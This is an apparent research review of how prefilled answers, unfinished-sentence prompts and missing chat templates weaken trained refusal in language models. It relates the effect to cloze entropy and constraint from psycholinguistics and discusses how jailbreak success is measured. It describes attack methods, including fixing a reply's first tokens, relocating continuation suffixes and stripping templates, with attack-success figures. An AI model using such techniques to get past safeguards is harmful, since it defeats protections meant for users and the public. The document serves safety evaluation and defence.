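# How strongly constraining contexts override trained refusal in language models

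## Refusal, prefixes and prefilled answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers who turn one into an assistant also train it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Continuing text plausibly and refusing usually don't conflict, because a refusal is a plausible reply to a question. A refusal is much less plausible in the middle of a sentence. After the words "To make tea, first boil the", almost any reader expects "water" rather than "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The question is what a model does when the unfinished sentence is part of a harmful answer, so that the plausible continuation is one it was trained not to write.

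Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found that when a prompt stops mid-sentence, models often complete the harmful sentence and tend to refuse only afterwards. The reason is less settled, but refusal may fail more often when the text leaves fewer plausible continuations. Psycholinguists call this property "constraint" and measure it with cloze entropy, the spread of the answers people give when they continue a fragment. No published study has tested this explanation directly on safety-trained models, so the evidence has to come from work with other aims.

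### How a model learns to continue and to refuse

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it has before it at any moment is the prefix, and from the prefix it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(next token | prefix). The software picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … y_T to a request x is therefore a product:

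P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

This formula does not depend on who wrote the earlier tokens. If someone else supplies the first five, the model computes the sixth exactly as if it had generated them itself.

In pretraining, developers adjust these probabilities until the model predicts a vast body of web text well. Refusal comes from the post-training that follows. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimization, which shifts the model towards the better of two answers. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, pointed out that the resulting model was trained for language modelling, instruction following and safety, and that a prompt can bring these "competing objectives" into conflict.

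Developers also no longer train only for refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with a newer method that focuses on the safety of the output. When a model trained with the newer method does not refuse, its reply may still be what the developer wanted.

Post-training usually happens inside a chat template, a fixed format that wraps each message in control tokens. These tokens mark where the text begins, where a turn ends, and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Refusal depends on them to a surprising degree. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how a small model learns from a larger one, but they also tested three unmodified small models with parts of the template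 removed. The figures are attack success rates on the HarmBench collection, roughly the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Full chat template | No start or end-of-turn markers | No role markers | Request as raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

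Llama's rate roughly triples without the template, while Gemma's barely changes. Qwen does worst with a damaged template and somewhat better with none. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B did worse with the template on complete questions, with a rate of 42.4% compared with 24.3% without it. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 16.7% to 32.9% when the template was removed. None of these requests was an unfinished sentence. An experiment that compares a question inside the template with a fragment outside it therefore changes two things, and the missing template could account for part of the difference.

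### Three places for the same words

A constraining text can appear in the user's message, at the start of the model's answer, or in raw text without a template. The tea sentence shows how these three cases differ.

Suppose a user sends the message "To make tea, first boil the". The chat template closes the user's turn after "the" and opens the assistant's. The model may well write "water", but because it is starting a new turn, grammar doesn't require it to finish the sentence, and it could instead ask what the user wants.

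Now suppose the user asks how to make tea, and whoever controls the software starts the assistant's turn with the same six words. This is called a prefill. The model is now partway through a sentence in its own answer, and anything except a noun would read as a malfunction. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) formally defines the operation as one in which the attacker fixes the first k tokens ŷ₁ … ŷ_k, so the model draws its own first token from P(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷ_k) instead of P(· | x).

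In the raw version, the model receives only the six words, with no user or assistant, and continues them as it would continue a page from the web.

Prefilling began as an ordinary convenience. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic's reference page *Create a Message* gives a harmless example, in which the user asks for the Greek name for the sun with three lettered options and the answer already begins "The best answer is (", so little besides a letter can follow. Some of the company's models no longer accept prefills. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the entry for October 7 lists prefill among the features that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. No provider can block prefills on an open-weight model, whose parameters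 anyone can download, because the person running it controls the entire prefix.

A completion attack presents a harmful request as an unfinished text for the model to continue. The text can be placed in the user's message or supplied as raw text, without access to the assistant's turn. Its position relative to the boundary between turns still matters a good deal. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a short suffix that prompts continuation to a harmful request. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually refused when the suffix was inside the user's turn, but produced harmful text far more often when it came just after that turn.

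### How researchers count a failure

String matching, the scoring method that takes the least effort, looks for refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success for the attacker. This can greatly overstate the success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks that translate the request into a less common language. String matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model (a second language model that grades the replies) gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final replies from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. String matching can also miss successful attacks. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) warns of replies that open with a refusal phrase and then comply, which string matching counts as safe. Completion attacks can cause the same error, since a reply may supply the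 harmful half of a sentence before it refuses.

Judge models assess the whole reply, but they have their own biases. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human raters on 500 replies. The judge labelled 43 replies unsafe that the humans had labelled safe, and all 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless discussion of the same subject. A yes-or-no judge examined in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reported a successful attack on 61 to 70% of harmless prompts, depending on the model, so it was detecting the absence of refusal. Judges can also disagree widely with each other. *MultiBreak* (2026) applied the two judges that Struppek and colleagues rely on to a different set of attacks, and for two target models the success rates they reported differed by about 30%.

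Kim and colleagues offer some reassurance here. They gave one set of Llama-3.1-8B outputs to four raters:

| Rater | Complete questions | Unfinished sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B as judge | 32.9% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B as judge | 27.1% | 55.2% |
| Human evaluation | 24.8% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 5.7% | 18.1% |

The levels differ more than threefold, but every rater found more harm after unfinished sentences. Comparisons within one study that use the same judge are more reliable than any absolute figure.

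Even that trust has a limit, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put into a formula. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Its errors lean in different directions, however, and the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. Prefilled answers could easily cause such a lean, because they look unlike ordinary ones. Struppek and colleagues hide the prefill from their judges, which avoids one bias but leaves the judges to grade a reply whose opening is missing.

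It helps to score refusal and harmful compliance separately, because a reply can fail to refuse and still contain nothing harmful. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) does this, and its judge agreed well with a human rater on both. One model in the study by Kim and colleagues had no instruction or safety training and usually ended the text immediately after a complete harmful question. Its attack success rate was 0% even though it never refused.

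The success rate is a share of requests, and it rises with the number of attempts when a request counts as a success if any one attempt works, as is often the case. With a chance p of success per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, this is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because, in a published comparison, one attack was judged more effective than another after getting 392 sampled responses per request while the other got one. Struppek and colleagues count a type of prefill as successful if any of five variants scores at least 0.8 out of 1 for helpfulness to the attacker. For their main figures, they require both judges to agree. They also give the model the same number of tries without a prefill, which makes the comparison fair even though the rates are high.

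Models that never give a harmful answer in a test can still differ in how likely they are to give one. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four models that gave no harmful answers when the software always took the most probable token. They then followed the other likely continuations and added up the probability of the harmful ones. This total was 0.004 on average for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

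### Three explanations

Suppose that a prefill does defeat refusal. At least three accounts of the failure are available, and they make different predictions.

The constraint explanation is the suspicion described at the outset. In an early version of it, Wei and colleagues proposed that refusals follow certain openings so rarely in pretraining text that the model's learned tendency to continue text plausibly overrides its refusal training. On this view, a prefix's effect should depend on how few plausible continuations it leaves. But "I'm sorry, but I can't" is also a highly constraining prefix, and it leads straight to a refusal. Constraint can override refusal only when refusing is not among the few continuations left, so measuring only how narrow the options are may not be enough to predict a prefix's effect.

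According to the position explanation, the wording of the prefilled text hardly matters. Struppek and colleagues note that safety training often teaches a model to give refusal tokens a high probability immediately after a harmful prompt. If training teaches little about later positions, a weakness known as shallow alignment, then any text that gets the model past the opening tokens should be enough to override refusal, even if it is dull and open-ended.

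The content explanation is that a prefix overrides refusal through its meaning. Words of agreement imply that the decision to comply has already been made; Kim and colleagues describe them as presupposing consent. An opening that names the harmful topic may also draw the answer towards it. This explanation predicts that a vague prefix will work if it agrees to help, and that a tightly constraining one will not if it neither agrees nor mentions the topic.

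The usual affirmative prefill cannot separate the effects of position, content and constraint, because it takes up the first tokens, agrees, names the topic and leads into the answer. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic opening. When they replaced that opening with "Hello!" as a control, the harmful answers stopped. This counts against the simplest form of the position explanation, though a greeting moves the model forward by only a token or two. The control cannot separate constraint from content, because "Hello!" provides neither. The relocated suffix tested by Deng and colleagues suggests that content is not the complete explanation, since the words stayed the same, but the move changed both position and constraint.

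Simple examples about tea could separate the three properties more cleanly. "To make tea, first boil the" allows about one next word but expresses no agreement. "Yes, gladly." expresses agreement but leaves almost everything after it open. "It was raining in the town that morning, and" only takes up space. The three explanations could also all be partly right, in which case the useful question is how much each property adds when the others stay fixed.

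## How psycholinguists measure constraint

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze task, in which people continue unfinished sentences, in 1953 as a test of readability. Taylor deleted words from a passage and counted how many of them readers could restore. The name "cloze" comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to see a broken circle as whole. Taylor chose the blanks at random, as Matuschak points out in notes on the 1953 paper, whereas an ordinary fill-in test places them to check specific knowledge. By 1956, in *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"*, Taylor was also using the method to gauge the "entropy" of prose, a quantity from information theory.

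In the version psycholinguists use now, the text stops just before a word the researcher has chosen, and each participant gives the first continuation that comes to mind. The share of people who give a particular word is its cloze probability. Stone, Nicenboim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of Constraint and Predictability in ERP*, use a small example to show how a measure of constraint follows from these probabilities. A woman's terrace gets too much sun, so she buys a large … If nine people out of ten write "umbrella" and one writes "hat", the cloze probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

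Surprisal turns a probability p into bits by taking −log₂ p. "Umbrella" has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and "hat" one of 3.32 bits. A word that everyone gives has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Cloze entropy is the average surprisal of the answers, with each answer weighted by how often people give it:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For the terrace sentence, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. If the ten people had written ten different words, each word would have a probability of 0.1 and the entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, which is easier to picture. That number is about 1.4 for the terrace sentence and 10 for the case where all ten words differ.

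Many studies use a simpler measure, the cloze probability of the most common answer. Bautista and Martin (2026), in *Not that cloze*, cite a convention that calls a sentence highly constraining if that answer reaches 67% and weakly constraining if it stays at or below 37%. They also show how much the simpler measure can miss:

| Shares of the answers (%) | Most common answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
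| 100 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 60, 40 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 60% | 1.77 bits |
| 50, 50 | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 70% | 1.36 bits |

The two distributions with a 60% favourite score the same on the simpler measure, although one has two answers and the other five. The last two rows show a problem with entropy. An even split between two words has lower entropy than a 70% favourite with three less likely alternatives, yet Bautista and Martin think it arguably reflects more uncertainty. The choice of measure hardly mattered in their data, since the two correlated above 0.96 in every group they tested.

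### Constraint and predictability

A word can be equally unpredictable in two contexts that differ in constraint, because constraint is a property of the whole context and predictability is a property of one word in it. "Hat" has a cloze probability of 10% after the terrace sentence, and it has the same probability after the other example sentence if it is among the ten different answers there. The terrace sentence is more constraining because nearly everyone expected the same other word.

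This distinction matters for refusal because a single rare continuation adds little to entropy. A continuation with a probability of 1% contributes only 0.07 bits, whether it is a refusal or an unusual noun.

A sentence can also have high entropy and still rule out a refusal. In *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, Sterner, Stadler and Knolle (2026) collected continuations for hundreds of German sentences. After "The little spider hid under the", the most common answer was "bed", which only 23% of people gave, and the entropy was 4.38 bits. Other answers included "table", "couch", "wardrobe", "leaf" and "fence", which are also nouns. A refusal would fit about as badly there as in "After gardening, she thoroughly washed her", where 93% of people wrote "hands" and the entropy was 0.47 bits. In *Limits on Lexical Prediction during Reading* (2016), Luke and Christianson found the same pattern on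 a larger scale: the meaning and grammatical form of the next word were often highly predictable when its identity was not. If grammar prevents a refusal, the entropy of the next word may be a poor measure of how strongly the context prevents it.

Psycholinguists can vary how predictable a word is without changing the words around it. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes a set of 216 sentence triplets that Brothers and Kuperberg built this way. All three sentences in one triplet end with "she has to wear glasses in class". The high-cloze version begins "Her vision is terrible and", the moderate one "She looks very different when", and the low one "Her mother was adamant that". Brothers and Kuperberg collected about 90 continuations per sentence, and across the set people gave the target word 91% of the time in the high-cloze condition, 20% in the moderate and 1% in the low. Since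 the last few words before the target are the same, any difference in how people read "glasses" has to come from the earlier context.

The triplets control the cloze probability of a word, but this does not always fix the entropy. In the high condition it nearly does, because if 91% of people agree, the entropy is at most about 0.7 bits, even if everyone else writes something different. In the low condition, one person in 90 wrote the target. The entropy could be anywhere from 0.1 bits, if the other 89 all wrote the same word, to 6.5 bits, if they all wrote different words. Brothers and Kuperberg published only the share of people who gave the target word, so an experimenter who wants triplets that differ in constraint would have to collect new answers or estimate the entropy in another way.

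### When a strongly constraining sentence ends unexpectedly

A refusal in mid-sentence is an unexpected ending to a constraining context. Stone and colleagues studied how readers react to milder unexpected endings. They measured event-related potentials (ERPs), the brain's electrical responses to a stimulus, recorded at the scalp and averaged over many trials. One response, the N400, is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger for unexpected words. Earlier studies had also found a later positive wave that seemed to depend on constraint, but their results conflicted and their samples were often small.

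The study used 224 sets of German sentences, each crossing two contexts with two nouns. In the set with the sunny terrace, the other context described a woman who likes to be cosy when she has time to herself and so buys a large umbrella or a large hat.

| Context and noun | Average cloze probability | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong constraint, "umbrella" | 79.6% | 0.68 bits |
| Strong constraint, "hat" | 5.5% | 0.68 bits |
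| Weak constraint, "umbrella" | 7.5% | 2.44 bits |
| Weak constraint, "hat" | 4.9% | 2.44 bits |

The main comparison is between the two sentences that end in "hat". The noun is almost equally unlikely in both, but the contexts differ in how strongly they predict a different word. Stone and colleagues included 64 people in the final analysis, each of whom read one sentence from every set, one word at a time.

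Predictability clearly affected the N400, with unlikely nouns producing a much larger response than likely ones in strongly constraining contexts. The effect of constraint on the N400 remained unresolved, with a Bayes factor of 0.76. The Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and a value of 1 favours neither. The researchers estimated that it would take at least 700 participants to show convincingly that constraint has no effect on the N400.

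Between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, constraint did affect the response to an unlikely noun, which was about 0.26 microvolts more positive for each one-bit drop in entropy (95% credible interval 0.05 to 0.48, Bayes factor 17). Stone and colleagues had expected this effect at the front of the head, where earlier work linked it to updating the interpretation of a sentence, but it was stronger towards the back, at about 0.60 microvolts per bit. They therefore read it as a P600, a response that researchers associate with detecting a conflict. They had not planned the analysis at the back of the head, so the effect's location and interpretation are less certain than the effect itself.

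This evidence suggests that an improbable word is harder to process when the context strongly predicts a different one. Luke and Christianson did not find this effect when they tracked readers' eyes over ordinary passages. Words were no harder to read when a competitor was more expected, and if anything they were easier. However, only 5% of the content words in their passages were highly predictable, so readers seldom had a strong expectation that could be violated.

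Such endings also affect memory. In *Unexpected words that become your best memories*, Höltje, Bader and colleagues (2025) had people read sentences such as one about searching the grass for a four-leaf "clover" or "daisy". In a surprise test after a 12-minute break, people were more likely to recognise strongly expected and highly unexpected words than moderately expected ones. An earlier study by members of the same group found that readers often falsely remembered seeing the expected word, even a day later.

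Unlike "hat" and "daisy", a refusal is usually an implausible ending. A closer parallel comes from Kuperberg and colleagues, whose work Stone and colleagues set out to replicate. In one of their passages, lifeguards hear of sharks near the beach and caution the "swimmers", the "trainees" or the "drawer". The unlikely but sensible "trainees" produced the late positive wave at both the front and the back of the head, while the senseless "drawer" produced it only at the back. "To make tea, first boil the I'm sorry" resembles the "drawer" ending but is also ungrammatical. However, these readers were reacting to a word someone else had picked, whereas a language model has to produce the word, and the ERP results don't show that a model has similar difficulty.

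### How much entropy real sentences have

For the Munich database, Sterner and colleagues collected single-word continuations of 619 German sentence beginnings from 231 people, who either read or heard the beginnings. Entropy averaged 2.97 bits, equivalent to about eight equally likely words, and ranged from 0 to 6.60 bits, equivalent to about 97. Everyone who completed "At night, the streetlamp gives off bright" wrote "light". At the other extreme, the most common answer to one beginning made up only 5% of the responses. The researchers wrote these everyday German sentences to range from low to high predictability, so the mean does not describe German in general.

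Other collections have quite different averages because the researchers wanted different kinds of sentences. Bautista and Martin tried to make all 330 of their sentences highly constraining, and the mean entropy was 1.05 bits for French speakers and 0.93 bits for Spanish speakers.

Small scoring decisions also change these figures. Sterner and colleagues merged singular and plural forms of a noun, and Stone and colleagues counted the German words for "umbrella" and "sun umbrella" as one answer. Counting such variants separately raises the entropy. In the extreme case, where the answers split evenly between two names for the same thing, it adds a full bit.

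Sample size introduces an error that always goes in the same direction on average. A small group will miss some of the rarer continuations, and the answers it does give then look more common than they are. Entropy calculated directly from the counts is therefore too low. A standard approximation puts the shortfall at

(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of people and K the number of different answers that are possible. Since K is unknown, researchers usually substitute the number of different answers they observed, which makes the correction itself a little too small. For 20 different answers from 40 people, it is 19 / (80 × 0.693), or 0.34 bits.

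The Munich norms use the uncorrected estimate. An average sentence in the database has about 29 different answers from 138 people, which implies a shortfall of roughly 0.14 bits. For the sentence with the most different answers (129), the shortfall would be at least 0.45 bits. A sentence that everyone completes with the same word gets no correction, so the error makes weakly constraining sentences look more constraining than they are and narrows the gap between strongly and weakly constraining sentences. Measured entropy also has a ceiling, because N people can give at most N different answers. With 20 people, the ceiling is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, slightly below the value Sterner and colleagues measured for the spider sentence. The approximation doesn't help near that ceiling, because the sample gives little indication of how many other answers there might be.

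Twenty answers per sentence is nevertheless normal in this field. Bautista and Martin tested how stable their results were by randomly splitting each group in half and comparing the entropies from the two halves, which had correlations between 0.67 and 0.71. Each half supplied only about ten answers per sentence, so the full norms should be somewhat more stable, but the entropy of an individual sentence is still a rough estimate.

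Constraint also depends on who is answering. Bautista and Martin compared French speakers with Spanish speakers who completed translations of the same sentences. The two groups had similar average entropies, but the correlation across sentences was only 0.55. One sentence described an elderly woman who bought potatoes and eggs because she wanted to prepare something. In Spanish, 90% of people answered "tortilla", the Spanish omelette, while the most common French answer came from 40%. Language dominance, or which of a person's languages is strongest, also mattered. Native speakers of Spanish or English who were fluent in French completed the French sentences with an average entropy of about 1.5 bits, compared with 1.05 for native French speakers. A cloze norm therefore depends on both the text and the population tested, and it may not carry over to a translation or to a different group of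 readers.

### Cloze answers and model probabilities

Surprisal and entropy can also be calculated from a language model's probabilities instead of a survey, which psycholinguists usually do to predict how people read. In *So Cloze yet So Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) list several reasons to doubt that cloze answers are the best predictor. Each person reports only one continuation, although readers may entertain many, and rare continuations may not appear unless the sample is large. Completing a sentence also differs from reading because it involves producing language, without time pressure. Using N400 recordings from 334 people, they found that surprisal from three models, GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT, matched the recordings more closely than cloze did, even though they had excluded every word that no one gave in the cloze task, which should have favoured cloze.

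Nair and Oh made a similar comparison for reading times. They used two measures from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each new word, and four from eye tracking. The data covered three collections of English text, including the Brothers and Kuperberg triplets. The model was the smallest version of GPT-2, which psycholinguists often use to predict reading times. For the four eye-tracking measures, adding GPT-2's surprisal to cloze surprisal improved predictions, but adding cloze surprisal to GPT-2's did not. Neither predicted the self-paced reading times very well. Nair and Oh cite one study with contrary evidence, *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences* by De Varda, Marelli and Amenta.

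Nair and Oh then tried to find out where GPT-2's advantage comes from by taking away one of its abilities at a time.

How finely a cloze survey can measure probability seems to matter a great deal. A word that no one gives has a cloze probability of zero and so an infinite surprisal, which a regression can't use. Nair and Oh dealt with this by adding one to each word's count and, in the version that worked best, 200 to the total number of answers. With 40 respondents, a word that all of them gave then gets a probability of 41/240, or 17%, and a word that none of them gave gets 1/240, or 0.4%, whether it was plausible or absurd. To limit GPT-2 to the same sample size, they drew as many words from its distribution as there had been respondents and calculated probabilities from those counts. GPT-2 then no longer predicted reading times better than cloze. A cloze survey with far more people might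 therefore predict reading times much better than existing ones.

The fit to reading times also fell when Nair and Oh grouped words with similar representations in the model, so that "couch" and "sofa", if grouped together, would share one probability. It fell again when they prevented GPT-2 from giving rare words individual probabilities. Both results suggest that fine distinctions among words help the model predict reading times, although people may not make these distinctions when they read.

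How much those distinctions matter depends on the mathematical relation between probability and effort. The review *Prediction in reading* explains that if the relation is linear, differences among very unlikely words should hardly affect reading. If it is logarithmic, only ratios count, so going from 5% to 10% has the same effect as going from 50% to 100%. Brothers and Kuperberg found a linear relation in their triplets. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* used five language models and six large datasets and found support for a logarithmic one. *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions* found that a combination of the two best fitted the N400. If the relation is even partly logarithmic, the difference in effort between a continuation with a probability of 1% and one with 0.01% is considerable.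 A mid-sentence refusal could easily fall in that range, which no cloze survey of ordinary size could measure.

In *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues argue that a model's surprisal can track reading times without explaining how people predict words, because models reach similar probabilities in quite different ways. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia, which both predict the next word, correlated at 0.92, but the intermediate stages of their computation looked very different. They also cite the Natural Stories Corpus, a popular collection of reading times that turned out to be misaligned by one word. Researchers had published successful surprisal analyses of it before anyone noticed. Surprisal can therefore fit reading times well even when it is paired with the wrong word, which makes a good fit weak evidence about how people process words.

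Surprisal also sometimes makes the wrong prediction. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, studied passages that lead readers to expect something unusual. If Mary is introduced as a surprising person, people tend to find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel, at least by the end of the sentence. In the nine models they tested, the introduction made "fork" more probable, but "shovel" remained the more probable of the two. Readers can expect something odd without expecting any particular odd thing, and the probabilities of individual words do not capture that.

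These objections apply to claims about human prediction. They matter less when the goal is only to rank sentences by constraint, though the ranking still depends on whether it uses human answers or model probabilities. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the two for 3,085 English sentences, and the best correlation they found was 0.45. Agreement was weakest for continuations that people rarely gave.

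## Measuring constraint in a language model

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation, including refusals that no respondent in a cloze survey would write. Constraint could then simply be the entropy of those probabilities. The result depends, however, on what counts as one continuation. Suppose a model continues "To make tea, first boil the" with "water" 70% of the time, "kettle" 20%, "milk" 8% and a refusal 2%. These invented figures give three different entropies:

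| What counts as one continuation | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A word (with the refusal as one item) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | 1.23 bits |
| A meaning (with "water" and "kettle" together) | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.54 bits |
| Refusing or continuing | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.14 bits |

If "milk" and the refusal swap probabilities, the refusal becomes four times as likely, but the first two entropies stay the same. Entropy depends only on the set of probabilities, not on which continuation has which probability.

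### Tokens, words and meanings

The measure of constraint that takes the least compute is the entropy of the next token, which requires a single pass through the model. But many words consist of several tokens, and the entropy of a whole word is the entropy of its first token plus the average entropy of the rest of the word once the first token is known. The first token's entropy can therefore underestimate the word's entropy but never overestimate it. For example, if half the probability goes to a first token that two equally likely words share, the estimate is half a bit too low.

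Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) compared first-token entropy with an estimate of whole-word entropy in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* For each context, they sampled 512 words from the smallest GPT-2 model, generating tokens until the next space, and averaged the words' surprisals. The relative error of first-token entropy was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, probably because more nouns and adjectives take several tokens. First-token entropy would therefore overstate constraint more for a fragment that needs a noun than for one that needs a preposition. Whole-word entropy improved predictions of self-paced reading times more than first-token entropy did, but it did slightly worse on five of six eye-tracking measures.

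Clark and colleagues also tried Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

H_α = log₂(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi entropy has a parameter α, called its order, and equals ordinary entropy when α = 1. At order 0 it depends only on the number of possible words, and at infinite order only on the probability of the most likely one. Order ½ gives rare words more weight than ordinary entropy does, and the whole-word version at this order predicted self-paced reading times much better. The same weighting would give more weight to refusals, which are often rare, but also to every other rare continuation.

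Even an exact word entropy covers only one word, and a model can write "water" and refuse in the next sentence. Entropy over longer continuations also counts differences in wording that hardly matter. One remedy is semantic entropy, which Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) credit to Kuhn and colleagues in *LLM Probability Concentration*. It is calculated by sampling many outputs, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the entropy of the groups. This requires whole continuations and a reliable way to judge whether two outputs mean the same thing. The method would group "umbrella" with "sun umbrella", and twenty wordings of a refusal together, but it would keep the different hiding places in the spider sentence separate, so that sentence would still look more open to a refusal than it is. Sampling also misses rare outcomes. A refusal with a probability of 0.1% has only a 40% chance of appearing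 in 512 samples.

The coarsest option keeps only two outcomes, refusing and continuing. If r is the refusal mass, the total probability of continuations that begin a refusal, the entropy is

h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

Computing h(r) requires a way to recognise refusals but no grouping of the other continuations. It does not measure constraint, because it gives no information about how many other continuations there are. h(r) also equals h(1 − r), so it cannot distinguish a model that nearly always refuses from one that hardly ever does.

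### Why entropy cannot predict refusal

A model's choice can be split into two steps, first whether to refuse and then which refusal or other continuation to write. The total entropy is the sum of the uncertainty in both steps:

H = h(r) + r × H(refusals) + (1 − r) × H(other continuations)

A model that refuses almost every time can have the same entropy H as one that almost never refuses. Suppose the entropy is 1 bit within the refusals and 1 bit within the other continuations. If the probability of refusal r is 0.98, then H is 0.14 + 0.98 + 0.02, or 1.14 bits. If r is 0.02, the last two terms swap and H is the same.

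In practice the two inner entropies differ, which makes the problem worse. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,000 attempted attacks on each of four safety-trained models and measured the average entropy per token in the replies. These values can be compared with each other, but not necessarily with the figures in bits above.

| Model | Safe replies | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
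| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to training, in which models repeatedly practise a small set of refusal patterns. Entropy was low from the first tokens of a refusal and stayed low. Within replies, entropy was lowest for words that named a risk and highest for words that signalled willingness to help. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B began "I'm sorry, but I". For harmless requests, by contrast, *SDialog* (2025) reports that the most likely first token, "Here", had an average probability of 0.26.

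The entropy values of harmful and safe replies still overlap. Harmful replies had a higher mean, by about 1.0 standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. If the values followed bell curves of equal width, a random harmful reply would have higher entropy than a random safe one about 76% of the time in the first model and 66% in the second.

Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward low-entropy replies, without labelling any reply as safe or harmful. The share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Lower entropy therefore went with more refusal, so low entropy in a safety-trained model can be a sign that the model is refusing. The constraint explanation seems to predict the opposite, but this result doesn't refute it, because the entropy figures are averages over finished replies and reflect the wording of refusals as well as how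 tightly the prefix constrains the reply.

The formula shows how easily the two cases could be confused. If refusals have an entropy of 0.5 bits and other continuations 3 bits, a model that refuses 98% of the time has a total entropy of 0.69 bits. If the prefix is instead as constraining as the terrace sentence, whose ordinary continuations had an entropy of 0.47 bits, a model that refuses 2% of the time has a total entropy of 0.61 bits.

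Low entropy sets a loose upper limit on refusal when the most likely continuation isn't a refusal. That continuation must have a probability of at least 2^(−H), so refusals can have a total probability of at most 1 − 2^(−H). For the terrace sentence the limit is 28%, which still allows quite different refusal rates. Entropy sets no corresponding lower limit, as the spider sentence shows.

### Constraint in one model, refusal in another

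Refusal training can lower a model's entropy, which would distort entropy as a measure of constraint. To avoid this, researchers can measure entropy in a reference model that has had no refusal training, then test whether it predicts refusals in the safety-trained model.

The obvious reference for measuring constraint is the pretrained base model from which the developer made the assistant. Yang and colleagues showed how much post-training changes the measurement, using a "branching factor" that converts the average entropy per token into an effective number of next tokens, as the previous section did for cloze answers. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the branching factor was usually two to five times lower after post-training, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Some of the gap may come from the chat template, which they applied to the prompts for the post-trained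 models. If an experimenter measured constraint in the assistant itself, many openings would look highly constraining only because training had given the model a habitual way to begin.

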